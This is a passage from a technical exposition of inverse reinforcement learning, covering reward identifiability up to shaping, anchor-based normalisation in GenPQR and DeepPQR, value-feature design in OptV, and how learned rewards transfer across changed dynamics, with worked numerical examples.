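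Two rewards with the same policy can therefore also differ only by shaping. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving this in 2002 for the economists' version of the model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to general state and action spaces. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) finds the same limit for diffusion policies. We can use such a policy to rank the actions within a state exactly, but not to compare one state with another.

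The maximum-entropy model is a favourable case for recovering the reward. If the expert always takes the best action, we learn which action is best but not by how much, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Cao and colleagues give an extreme example in which the expert's action can have any positive reward and every other action has zero. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits the expert's behaviour, since it makes every action optimal.

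### Does the person like the room?

In the one-room example, the person stays 80% of the time, γ is 0.9, and assuming that leaving pays 0 gave a reward of −0.062 for staying. If leaving pays 1 instead, the same calculation gives

V = 1 − ln 0.2 = 2.609

Q(stay) = 2.609 + ln 0.8 = 2.386

θ = 2.386 − 0.9 × 2.609 = 0.038

The person now likes the room slightly, although the behaviour is identical. The change in reward is shaping with c = 1 in the room and c = 0 after the episode ends, which adds 1 to the reward for leaving and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to the reward for staying. The sign of θ changes when the reward for leaving is about 0.62. We therefore can't tell whether the person likes the room without knowing something about the reward for leaving it.

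Adding the same constant to every reward also sometimes leaves behaviour unchanged. In the never-ending processes that Cao and colleagues consider, the constant raises the value of every state equally. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, warns that adding a constant is safe only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. In the room example, the person controls the length by deciding when to leave. Adding 1 to both rewards, from 0.038 and 1 to 1.038 and 2, makes each extra minute attractive, and the person would then leave only about once in 4,000 minutes.

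If an agent divides its Q-values by an unknown temperature τ before applying the softmax, its behaviour determines only r/τ, so the scale of the reward is also undetermined. With the reward for leaving fixed at 0, the same behaviour gives a reward for staying of −0.062 if τ is 1 and −0.62 if τ is 10. The signs and order of these rewards don't depend on τ, but we can't use their size to judge how much the person cares.

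### Why linearly solvable problems look exempt

Dvijotham and Todorov write that in linearly solvable problems the policy determines both the value function and the cost. They consider this a major advantage for cognitive and neural science, where researchers want to know what an agent is trying to achieve. The corridor example seems to support them, since the expert's moves gave a cost of 0.41 in each cell without a choice of normalisation.

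The assumptions of the class allow the expert's behaviour to determine the cost. The unknown cost depends on the state alone, the control cost is a KL divergence with a known weight, and the passive dynamics are known. The corridor has only two unknown costs, and the expert's moves supply two independent probabilities. Shaping would add c(s) − Σ π(s′|s) c(s′) to the cost. The second term depends on the probabilities the agent chooses, so it can't be part of a state cost. It can't be part of the control cost either, because the KL formula already fixes that cost.

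Even then, we can infer the relative values of two states from behaviour only if there is some state, possibly one of the two, where the agent can choose either as its next state, or if a chain of such choices connects them. In the corridor, we can infer the relative values of A and B from the choice in A between staying and moving to B. If a walker in A must always move to B, every visit to A leads to a visit to B, so only the sum of the two cells' costs affects any choice. If the expert still moves from B to the goal with probability 5/6, that sum is ln 3, or about 1.10, and every way of dividing it between the cells fits the behaviour equally well.

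Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary maximum-entropy problems with a reward that depends only on the state. If the dynamics are deterministic and some reward of this kind explains the behaviour, the behaviour determines that reward up to a constant exactly when these chains connect all the states. But most policies have no state-only reward that explains them, because the reward would have to satisfy one equation for each state-action pair with only one unknown per state.

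AIRL, the adversarial method that Tesfazgi and colleagues used for comparison, relies on this restriction. It learns a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to recover the reward and h is meant to account for the shaping. Kang shows that with deterministic dynamics and perfect training, the whole score equals log π, which an ordinary classifier could also estimate. g can be separated from h only if the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are well connected and covered by the data, and training has reached its exact equilibrium.

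### When the passive dynamics are unknown too

The uniqueness of the cost in linearly solvable problems disappears if we also have to learn the passive dynamics. The shaping term that didn't fit into the control cost can now change the passive dynamics instead:

KL(π‖p) − Σ π(s′|s) c(s′) = KL(π‖p̃) − log Z(s)

where p̃(s′|s) = p(s′|s) exp(c(s′)) / Z(s), and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. A problem with passive dynamics p̃ and state cost q(s) + c(s) − log Z(s) therefore has the same optimal policy as the original.

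Choosing c = −v makes the expert's own policy the passive dynamics and every state cost zero. In the corridor, the expert would then be following passive dynamics that move it from A to B two thirds of the time and from B to the goal five sixths of the time. Intermediate choices of c also fit the behaviour. With c = −v/2, the passive probabilities of moving on are 59% in A and 69% in B, and the state costs are 0.22 in A and 0.27 in B, whereas the original costs were equal.

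The passive dynamics of a pendulum follow from physics, but for a commuter somebody has to assume how a driver with no preferences would move through the city. This assumption has the same role as assuming a reward for leaving the room. The need for it weakens Dvijotham and Todorov's case for using the method in cognitive science, where a person's passive behaviour is seldom known. Recording several people with the same passive dynamics helps only partly, because in a well-connected problem with a known final cost it determines how their costs differ, but not the costs themselves.

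### Using more varied behaviour

We can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by observing two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that the two agents' policies usually determine the reward up to a constant. The two problems have to differ enough that only a constant shaping function can explain both policies.

Suppose a second, less patient person has the same rewards as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. This person stays 60% of the time if leaving pays 0 and staying pays −0.062, but 46% of the time if leaving pays 1 and staying pays 0.038. Both pairs of rewards explain the first person's behaviour equally well, so observing the second person distinguishes between them. However, it is hard to find two people with the same rewards and to know both of their discount factors. Small errors in the estimated policies also cause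 large errors in the reward if the two decision problems are nearly alike.

A deadline can help in a similar way. If the room closes at a known time and nothing follows, the person has no future to consider in the last minute, so the odds of staying depend only on the difference between the two rewards. The person stays 48% of the time if the reward for leaving is 0 and 28% if it is 1. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this to work. The reward must not change over time, the final reward must be known, every state must be reachable at some common time step, and the actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths. The record must also contain many episodes, because the policy changes as the deadline approaches.

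### Anchor actions

Economists more often fix the level by assuming that they know the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. A natural anchor is doing nothing, such as an airline staying out of a market. *Deep PQR* (2020) brought this approach to neural networks.

Writing a₀ for the anchor action and setting its reward to zero gives

V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′)], averaging over the next states after a₀

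This equation describes the value of a fixed policy that always takes the anchor action, with −log π(a₀|s) as the reward. It is therefore linear, with no maximum or log-sum-exp, and has exactly one bounded solution. Once we know V, the remaining probabilities give every Q-value, and the Bellman equation gives every reward. In the room, leaving ends the episode, so the equation reduces to V = −ln 0.2.

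Kang stresses that an anchor is a normalisation and not a restriction, because every policy with positive probabilities has a reward that satisfies it, whereas a state-only reward rules out most policies. The drawback of an anchor is that a wrong one can't be detected from the data. In a process that never ends, an anchor reward that is wrong by the same amount in every state shifts all the rewards by that amount, which is harmless. An error that varies between states is more serious. If replacing a bus engine costs more at high mileage but the model assumes a fixed cost, the estimated maintenance costs will also be wrong.

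DeepPQR first estimates the policy, then learns the anchor action's Q-function from the transitions where the expert took that action, and finally fits a reward network. The second step uses only those transitions, so it has little data when the expert rarely takes the anchor action.

### Classify, evaluate and subtract

GenPQR replaces the single anchor with a known average. The user chooses a reference policy μ and specifies its average reward g(s) in each state:

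Σ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s), summing over the actions a

If μ always takes one action, this is an ordinary anchor. If μ chooses uniformly and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action, and take the logarithm of its probabilities as an estimate of log π.
2. Treat log π − g as a reward and evaluate the reference policy under it, which means solving Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)].
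3. Subtract the average Q-value in each state and add the known average reward: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′|s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

The second step can use repeated regression. Q starts at zero. Each round uses the current Q to calculate the right-hand side for every recorded transition, then fits a regression to the results to get the next Q. The reference policy stays fixed, so no policy has to be optimised.

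The proof that this gives the right answer starts from log π, which is already a valid reward. Every other valid reward is log π + c(s) − γ E[c(s′)] for some c. Requiring its average under μ to equal g gives

c(s) = g(s) − Σ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ E[c(s′)], averaging over the next states under μ

This is again the equation for the value of a fixed policy, so it has exactly one bounded solution, and c is minus the average Q-value from the second step. Exactly one valid reward therefore satisfies the normalisation.

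Suppose the two rewards in the room example must add up to zero. The uniform reference policy gives Q(leave) = −1.609 and Q(stay) = −1.723, which average −1.666. Subtracting this average gives a reward of −0.057 for staying and 0.057 for leaving. Changing the normalisation requires repeating only the second and third steps, because the estimated policy stays the same.

The known quantity can also be the reference policy's value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that fixing this value in every state is equivalent to fixing the policy's average reward. For example, a hospital might know how patients fare on average under standard care without knowing the benefit of any single treatment.

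### Tests with rare anchors and many actions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares GenPQR with DeepPQR in a simulation with five-dimensional continuous states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Each trajectory has ten steps, and the anchor action really does have a reward of zero. Both methods start from the same policy estimate, which comes from AIRL. The table gives averages over 100 random seeds:

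| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR, squared error | GenPQR, squared error | DeepPQR, correlation | GenPQR, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage is large when anchor actions are scarce and small when there are over 6,000 of them. The last row has both more trajectories and a more common anchor action, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributes to the difference. GenPQR was also about 30% faster in every setting.

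A second test kept the number of trajectories at 2,500 and raised the number of actions from 5 to 40, which reduced the anchor observations from about 6,400 to 800. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's squared error was above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. This fits the explanation that GenPQR does better because its regression uses data from every action.

The choice of classifier and regression also matters. In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR had an error of 0.37 with a policy from behavioural cloning and 0.63 with one from AIRL, compared with 0.79 for DeepPQR. When boosted decision trees replaced the neural network in the second step, GenPQR's error rose to 1.07, above DeepPQR's. Using log π directly as the reward gave an error of 3.40. AIRL's state-only reward had a correlation of −0.01 with the true reward, which is unsurprising because the true reward depended on the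 action.

The last experiment used a second dataset to find the normalisation. The first simulated dataset recorded states and actions but no rewards, and the second recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions. The second dataset gives the expert's average reward in each state, which can serve as g when the expert's policy is the reference. In a problem with 20 actions, adding 100 trajectories from the second dataset did not improve on an ordinary anchor. With 5,000, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.21.

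These results are good evidence that GenPQR uses data more efficiently than DeepPQR. They don't measure how well either method works when the normalisation is wrong, because the simulation was built to satisfy it. The transitions were also deterministic apart from resets at the boundary, so the regression had little randomness to average out.

### When any valid reward will do

For some purposes, we don't need to choose among the valid rewards at all. Shaping adds c(s) to the total reward from state s under every policy, so the difference between two policies stays the same. The four rewards below all explain the person who stays 80% of the time. The totals leave out the maximum-entropy bonus for randomness, which is zero for both policies:

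| Assumption | Reward for staying | Reward for leaving | Total if always staying | Total if always leaving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is log π | −0.223 | −1.609 | −2.231 | −1.609 | −0.622 |
| Leaving pays 0 | −0.062 | 0 | −0.622 | 0 | −0.622 |
| Rewards add up to 0 | −0.057 | 0.057 | −0.565 | 0.057 | −0.622 |
| Leaving pays 1 | 0.038 | 1 | 0.378 | 1 | −0.622 |

We can tell that staying in the room forever is worse for the person than leaving at once, even though we can't tell whether they like the room. Someone who only wants to compare policies can therefore train a classifier π, use log π as the reward and skip the normalisation.

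This holds only while the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the predicted probability that the person stays is 60% under the second reward in the table and 46% under the fourth. With log π as the reward, the value function is zero at any discount factor, so the prediction remains 80%.

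## What each kind of basis must be able to represent

A normalisation picks one reward from the many that fit, but a method can only find that reward if its features can represent it. Levine and Koltun hold that good value-function bases are difficult to construct. Two years earlier, Dvijotham and Todorov had granted that cost features are generally easier to design, but argued that a method using them still has to solve the forward problem, and that its solver needs features for values or policies as well. They concluded that a method with cost features has the harder feature problem, because it needs two sets of features and OptV needs one.

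### When a reward-first method needs two sets

The reply holds for problems too large to solve with a table. To predict how people react to each other, Huang and colleagues needed features for the reward and a regression for the values at every backward step. Good reward features would not have made up for a poor regression.

The reply fails in small problems, because a table of values needs no features. The maximum-entropy algorithm, for example, can store one value for each road segment in Pittsburgh and solve the forward problem exactly. The reply also fails for some methods in large problems. Levine and Koltun's local method calculates the slope of the remaining reward along the expert's path directly from the reward features. The residual methods use a free multiplier at each visited state, and Klein and colleagues calculate their value features from the reward features and the expert's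 behaviour.

Value features also differ in how demanding they are, which a count of feature sets doesn't show. A forward solver is given the candidate reward, so it can calculate target values at as many states as needed, and its features can be numerous and generic. OptV has to fit its value features to the expert's recorded moves, which may be few and may miss whole regions of the state space. One set of features fitted to scarce data can therefore be harder to get right than two sets when the solver can generate its own data for one of them.

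### One wall on a grid

A simple reward can have a complicated value function. Suppose an agent on a 5-by-5 grid moves up, down, left or right, and every move has a reward of −1 until it reaches the goal G. A wall of three cells stands next to the goal. The table gives the number of steps to the goal from each cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
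| Row 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | wall | 1 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | wall | G |
| Row 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | wall | 1 |
| Row 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

One constant feature represents the reward, which doesn't depend on the wall because the wall is part of the dynamics. Without the wall, two features would be enough to represent the value function, the number of columns to the goal and the number of rows. The wall adds four steps to the path from every cell behind it in row 3, and two steps from those in rows 2 and 4. If the grid extended another hundred columns to the left, the same three wall cells would change 300 more values. A designer could add a feature for these extra steps, but would have to work out the detours first.

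Leaving the feature out distorts the reward. If we ignore the wall and use only the column and row distances, the cell in row 3, column 3 has a value of −2 and its three open neighbours have values of −3. For an agent that always takes the best move, the implied reward in that cell is −2 − (−3) = +1 instead of −1. An agent that followed these values would walk into the dead end and then step in and out of it forever.

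Value features aren't always at such a disadvantage. For the particle on a spring, the value function and the running cost are both quadratic, so they are equally easy to represent.

### Why a weighted sum of value features gives a curved family of costs

The formula that turns values into costs is nonlinear, so a weighted sum on one side generally doesn't become a weighted sum on the other. Take a linearly solvable problem in which a walker on a long row of positions x moves left or right with equal probability under the passive dynamics. Let the only value feature be the position, so that v(x) = wx. The formula for the cost gives

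q = wx + log[½ exp(−w(x − 1)) + ½ exp(−w(x + 1))] = log[½(exp(w) + exp(−w))]

The cost is the same at every position. It is 0.43 when w is 1 or −1 and 1.33 when w is 2, so doubling the weight from 1 to 2 roughly triples the cost. The value functions for w = 1 and w = −1 add up to zero everywhere, and their sum has zero cost even though each has a positive cost.

Holding the policy fixed, as the economists do with their expected feature totals, makes the relation linear because a plain average over the next states replaces the logarithm of a sum.

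### A small error in the values can swamp the reward

The rearranged Bellman equation, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], subtracts one large number from another. If every estimated Q-value is within ε of the truth, then so is V, because the log-sum-exp can't increase the largest error. The reward is then within (1 + γ)ε of the truth. The error reaches that limit when Q is too high by ε and the values of the next states are too low by ε.

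With a discount factor γ of 0.99, rewards near 1 add up to values near 100. A 1% error in the values is then an error of 1, which can cause an error of up to 1.99 in the reward. A true reward of 1 could therefore be estimated as anything from −0.99 to 2.99. An error in the reward has a milder effect on the values. If the reward is wrong by at most δ, the values are wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ), so a 1% error in a reward of 1 causes an error of at most 1 in a value of 100, or 1%.

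The worst case requires errors of opposite signs in neighbouring states. If every value is too high by 1, the reward is wrong by only 0.01. The reward error therefore depends mainly on how much the value error varies from one state to the next. Smooth features tend to produce smooth errors where the true value function is smooth, but not at a wall, where nearby cells can have very different values.

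Fitting the expert's choices doesn't correct errors shared by all actions in a state, so a learner can imitate the expert well even if its reward is badly wrong in individual states.

### Placing value features where the expert goes

Dvijotham and Todorov had a further answer to the difficulty of designing value features, which was to let the data design them. OptVA, their version of OptV for continuous states, divides each of its Gaussian bumps by the sum of all the bumps at that point:

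fᵢ(x) = exp(θᵢ · s(x)) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ · s(x))

The vector s(x) lists the number 1, the coordinates of the state, and their squares and products, and θᵢ determines the position and shape of bump i. A pendulum's state has two coordinates, so s(x) has six entries, and ten features have 60 shape parameters and ten weights. The division makes the features sum to one everywhere, so each state's value is a weighted average of the ten weights. Without it, the bumps would fade to zero far from their centres, and a distant state would seem to have no future cost. That may be one reason Dvijotham and Todorov got better results with the normalised version.

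OptVA first groups the visited states with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and puts a bump at the centre of each group. The reasoning is that a good controller spends most of its time in good states, where the value function needs the most detail. The spacing between neighbouring centres determines the bumps' initial widths.

With the bumps fixed, the negative log-likelihood is convex in the weights, so OptVA finds the best weights quickly. It then takes a gradient step on the positions and shapes of the bumps, and repeats both steps. Because the weights are optimal before each gradient step, a small change in them has no first-order effect on the fit, so OptVA can compute the gradient for the bumps without accounting for that change.

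The search over bumps isn't convex, so it needs a good starting point. Dvijotham and Todorov think the inverse problem has an advantage here, because it comes with data that show where the features should go and the forward problem doesn't. With fixed features, the forward and inverse computations take about the same amount of work in linearly solvable problems.

One test of OptVA used a pendulum that had to behave like a metronome, moving at a constant speed in either direction. The immediate state cost depended only on velocity and was lowest at 2.5 and −2.5. The pendulum also had position limits, and its velocity dropped to zero when it hit one, so the future cost depended on position as well as velocity.

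The 12,000 recorded moves were too few for a lookup table, because a grid as fine as the 70-by-70 one in the other pendulum test would average fewer than three moves per cell. With clustering alone, OptVA's ten bumps gave a value function that only vaguely resembled the correct one. The match improved once the algorithm adapted the bumps.

This is good evidence for adapting the features, but the state had only two dimensions and the expert fitted the model exactly. OptVA also averages over the next state with a small local grid, which Dvijotham and Todorov acknowledge won't be feasible in high dimensions. (They suggest replacing the grid with standard approximations for Gaussian integrals.)

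Levine and Koltun attribute OptV's trouble in the unvisited parts of their navigation task to value features that "do not impose meaningful structure on the reward". Clustering makes this worse because it places no basis functions in states the expert never visits.

### Computing value features from the policy

*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) goes further and calculates the value features from the expert's policy. The algorithm first fits a policy with a limited number of parameters to the recorded actions. If no other parameter values give a higher expected reward, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the parameters is zero. This gives one linear equation in the Q-values for each parameter. A standard matrix decomposition then finds a set of features that spans all the solutions.

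The algorithm turns these value features into reward features by subtracting their average under the policy in each state, which requires neither a model of the dynamics nor a forward solve. It then chooses the reward that most strongly penalises deviations from the expert's policy.

With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 Q-values, so the equations for a policy with 10 parameters leave at least 90 features. A more flexible policy leaves fewer, but never fewer than 20, one for each state.

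A fully flexible policy causes a different problem if the expert acts at random. In the one-room example, a policy that can choose any probability of staying has a zero gradient only if staying and leaving have equal Q-values. Otherwise, choosing the better action more often would improve the policy. Subtracting the average then leaves a reward of zero, so the method relies on a suitably restricted policy. The method partly answers Levine and Koltun's objection because nobody designs the value features by hand, but the designer still has to supply knowledge by choosing the restriction.

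### Building reward features from a long list

Methods that produce reward features automatically usually start with more simple features than they need and select from them. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, which joins simple features into logical conjunctions such as "driving fast and close to a police car".

A highway test shows why selecting features matters. The expert's average speed was 2.41, and FIRL's was 2.31. Two methods that used a weighted sum of all the features drove at about 1.06, close to the slowest speed, as did a boosting method that could construct new features but could not discard irrelevant ones. When started with a single relevant feature, the boosting method matched the expert's average speed, but it still sometimes drove too fast in the right lane, which the expert avoided.

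A year later, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun replaced the conjunctions with the kind of Gaussian-process reward that Levine and Koltun later used in their local method. Their algorithm, GPIRL, interpolates the reward from a set of reference points. In principle, the number of points needed depends on the complexity of the reward rather than the size of the environment. A reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points, even if its value function has to account for many detours.

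Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on a 32-by-32 objectworld. The reward was positive near both of two particular colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more example paths of eight steps each, the policies from GPIRL's rewards were as good as those from the true reward. With 32 examples, it also worked well with up to 12 colours, most of them irrelevant. Maximum-entropy learning did worse because a weighted sum of the features couldn't represent the combination of two colours. Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for weighted sums, and they expect the two methods to do about equally well when good linear features are already available.

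In 2013, Choi and Kim returned to conjunctions in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with a prior that favours short lists of them. On an objectworld, their method found four features, whereas FIRL produced 21. The two features with the largest weights were exactly the two conditions in the true reward, and the other two involved an irrelevant colour.

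GPIRL and Choi and Kim's method both solve the forward problem for every candidate reward. All three methods also need a person to supply every relevant simple feature. There is still little research on learning compact rewards automatically, according to *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024).

### Features that survive a Bellman update

GenPQR's second step finds Q by repeated regression, so the value features must represent every intermediate regression target as well as the final Q.

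The *inherent Bellman error* measures how badly they can fail. Take any function that the features can represent, apply one Bellman update, and find the closest function that the features can represent. The inherent Bellman error is the largest gap that any starting function can produce:

ε_F = max over f in F of [min over h in F of the largest |Tf − h|]

Here F is the set of functions the features can represent, and T is the Bellman update.

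In Kang's two-state example, a value feature can represent the true values but not always the result of an update. The feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. All the true values are zero, so a weight of zero is exactly right. But starting from a weight of 1, one update with γ = 0.99 gives 1.98 in both states. If the weight can take any value, the closest the feature can get is 1.32 and 2.64, an error of 0.66 in each state. If the weight must lie between −1 and 1, the closest values are 1 and 2, and the inherent Bellman error is 0.98. Without the feature, only the zero function would remain, and the error would be zero. Adding a value feature can therefore make repeated regression worse, even when the old features could already represent the true values.

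OptV fits values directly to the expert's choices, so its features only have to represent the final value function. If a reward-first method solves the forward problem by repeated regression, its features have to represent the result of every update, for every candidate reward it tries. GenPQR has to meet this requirement for only one reward and one fixed policy. OptV's weaker requirement supports Dvijotham and Todorov's reply for large problems.

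### GenPQR's error bound, term by term

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, with high probability, the root-mean-square error of GenPQR's reward is at most

√C₁ × [√C₂ γ^K E₀ + κ(ε_F + ρ_Q) + √(2/p) (1 + κ + γ√C₃/(1 − γ)) ρ_π]

with κ = 1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ). The average is over the expert's own states and actions, so the bound gives no guarantee about places the expert never visits.

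- C₁ is the largest ratio between the reference policy's probability of an action and the expert's. If the reference is an anchor action that the expert takes 1% of the time, C₁ is 100, which multiplies the whole bound by 10.
- C₂ and C₃ measure how well the record covers the states and actions that matter under the reference policy. Both are 1 in the best case.
- The first term in the brackets is the error from stopping after K rounds of regression, where E₀ is the error of the initial guess. With γ = 0.9 and eight rounds, 43% of E₀ remains.
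- The second term adds the inherent Bellman error ε_F to the regression's sampling error ρ_Q. In the best case, κ is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. More data reduces ρ_Q but not ε_F.
- The third term comes from the policy estimate. ρ_π is the square root of a bound on the average KL divergence between the true and estimated policies, and p is a lower limit on the probability of any action. Rare actions matter because a small error in their probability causes a large error in its logarithm.

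The bound is loose, but it is useful for showing which quantities matter. Even with perfect coverage, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, the factor in front of ρ_π is about 283, so a KL divergence of only 0.0001 contributes 2.8 to the bound, more than a typical reward of 1.

The experiments used eight rounds with γ = 0.9 and did much better than the bound suggests. One likely reason is that GenPQR subtracts each state's average Q-value, which cancels any error shared by all the actions in that state.

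GenPQR did worse with boosted trees than with a neural network, but this may be partly because the trees ran for only four rounds, and not only because of the choice of function. Stopping after four rounds leaves 66% of the initial error in the first term of the bound, instead of 43%.

In the experiment with two datasets and 20 actions, using the true policy and the true average rewards instead of estimates reduced the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.10. The remaining error came from the second step alone.

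### What neural networks change

A neural network learns its own features, so nobody has to design bumps or list conjunctions. A large network can also represent many more functions, which often reduces the approximation error. But learning a reward directly from the raw state is difficult, because the network has to discover at the same time which features matter and how to combine them (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*).

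When neural networks replace hand-chosen features, Dvijotham and Todorov's count of feature sets becomes a count of networks. Generative adversarial imitation learning needs two networks, while IQ-Learn needs one when the actions are discrete. As before, a network can predict values near 100 to within 1% and still imply a reward that is off by 1.99 when the true reward is 1.

Networks also need data about what they have to represent. A value network can learn about the detours behind the wall only from trips that start there or from a solver that computes them. A reward network could learn from trips elsewhere on the grid that each step has a reward of −1, but a solver would still have to find the detours.

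## Using what was learned under different dynamics

Adding the wall to the grid after learning leaves the reward of −1 per step correct but makes the learned values of the cells behind the wall wrong. Osa and colleagues similarly warn that OptV's value function may need dynamics similar to those it was learned under. But OptV also recovers a cost, and a learned reward doesn't always remain valid when the dynamics change either.

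### A corridor that is harder to walk

We can check this by hand in the two-cell corridor. The expert's moves gave a cost of ln 1.5 in each cell and desirabilities of 1/5 in A and 2/5 in B. Suppose the floor in A becomes sticky, so that the passive probability of moving from A to B falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the probability of staying in A rises to 3/4. Nothing else changes.

A cost of ln 1.5 makes exp(−q) equal to 2/3, so the linear Bellman equation gives

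z(A) = 2/3 × [3/4 z(A) + 1/4 z(B)]

z(B) = 2/3 × [1/2 z(A) + 1/2]

The first line simplifies to z(B) = 3z(A), and the second then gives z(A) = 1/8 and z(B) = 3/8. Multiplying the passive probabilities by these desirabilities gives 3/32 for staying in A and 3/32 for moving to B, so the optimal probability of advancing is 1/2. With the old desirabilities, the products are 0.15 and 0.10, so the walker advances with probability 0.4.

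The table shows how much each kind of reuse costs in the sticky corridor:

| What the walker reuses | A to B | B to goal | Expected total cost from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recovered cost, solved again | 50% | 89% | 2.08 |
| The old values | 40% | 83% | 2.16 |
| The expert's old move probabilities | 67% | 83% | 2.20 |
| Nothing (passive dynamics) | 25% | 50% | 4.05 |

The recovered cost gives the correct behaviour under the new dynamics, as Osa and colleagues would expect. The values learned under the old dynamics are wrong, but acting on them loses only about 4% and works slightly better than copying the expert's moves. A bigger change in the dynamics, such as the wall on the grid, would cause a larger loss.

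The cost or reward has to be calculated with the dynamics the expert faced, and the forward problem then has to be solved once under the new dynamics. Putting the old values and the new passive dynamics into the formula for q gives a cost in A of ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22 instead of 0.41, and the old values are exactly optimal for that wrong cost. IQ-Learn's implicit reward has the same problem. If a user calculates Q(s, a) − γV(s′) from transitions in a new environment, the learned Q already solves the soft Bellman equation for the resulting reward, so training on that reward reproduces the old policy.

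### When a recovered reward fails as well

The corridor is an easy case because its cost depends on the state alone and the passive dynamics are known. In general, a learner recovers the true reward plus some unknown shaping. Write P₁c for the expected value of c in the next state under the old dynamics, and P₂c for the same expectation under the new ones. The recovered reward is then r + c − γP₁c, which we can rewrite as

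r + c − γP₁c = (r + c − γP₂c) + γ(P₂ − P₁)c

The part in brackets is the true reward with shaping that is valid for the new dynamics, so the shaping doesn't change the optimal behaviour. The last term is an error that does change it, unless that term is also valid shaping. The error is zero for any action whose outcome hasn't changed, and for every action if c is the same in all states.

In the one-room example, suppose the door starts to stick, so that an attempt to leave fails nine times out of ten. Three of the rewards that explained the original behaviour now give different predictions:

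| Assumption | Reward for staying | Reward for leaving | Chooses to stay, normal door | Chooses to stay, sticking door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving pays 0 | −0.062 | 0 | 80% | 59% |
| Leaving pays 1 | 0.038 | 1 | 80% | 45% |
| Reward is log π | −0.223 | −1.609 | 80% | 80% |

If the true reward for leaving is 0, only the first prediction is right. The second reward assigns 1 to every attempt to leave, including failed ones. With log π as the reward, the prediction stays at 80%, as it did when the discount factor changed.

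Shaping does no harm if it is computed from actual transitions, as c(s) − γc(s′), where s′ is the state the agent reaches. In the second row, the reward for a successful exit would still be 1, but the reward for a failed attempt would be only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The average reward then adjusts to the new door, and the prediction returns to 59%. A reward network that takes only the state and action as input can't adjust this way, because it has already averaged over the old outcomes. This limitation applies to LFIRL, whose reward network was convenient because it doesn't need the next state.

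A value-first method can therefore transfer what it learned, but only after someone has extracted the reward and normalised it correctly.

### Early transfer tests with state-only rewards

One way to keep shaping out of the reward is to let it depend only on the state, as AIRL does. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to learn rewards that still work when the dynamics change. They call a learned reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. When the true reward depends only on the state and the states are sufficiently connected, they prove that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour is disentangled for all dynamics. They also prove that only a state-only reward can be disentangled for all dynamics.

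The first test of AIRL used random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward up to a constant. A version whose reward also depended on the action recovered a shaped reward, and after the transition probabilities changed, a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than random choice.

In the second test, a wall in a maze moved between training and testing, so the agent had to pass it on the right instead of the left. Only the version with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The third test disabled and shrank two legs of a four-legged simulated robot. Training on AIRL's state-only reward gave an average score of 130, and the robot learned to crawl forward on its hind legs. Training on the true reward gave 316, while a policy copied from the undamaged robot by generative adversarial imitation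 learning scored −59.

The state-only reward clearly transferred, although the robot earned only about 41% of what the true reward made possible. Restricting the reward to states also hurt performance when the dynamics stayed the same. On a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert. A state-only reward can't represent a penalty for effort, because that penalty depends on the action.

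### Watching the expert in two environments

If the reward has to depend on actions, more varied demonstrations can replace the restriction. Someone who watched the same person with a normal door and then with a sticking one could tell the three rewards in the table apart, because they predict 59%, 45% and 80%.

The value-first formula of Cao and colleagues can do this without an inner loop. In each environment, the reward is log π plus the value of the current state minus the discounted expected value of the next. The reward is the same in both environments, so we look for two value functions that make the two expressions equal. Let v₁ be the value of being in the room with the normal door and v₂ the value with the sticking door. Leaving and staying then give

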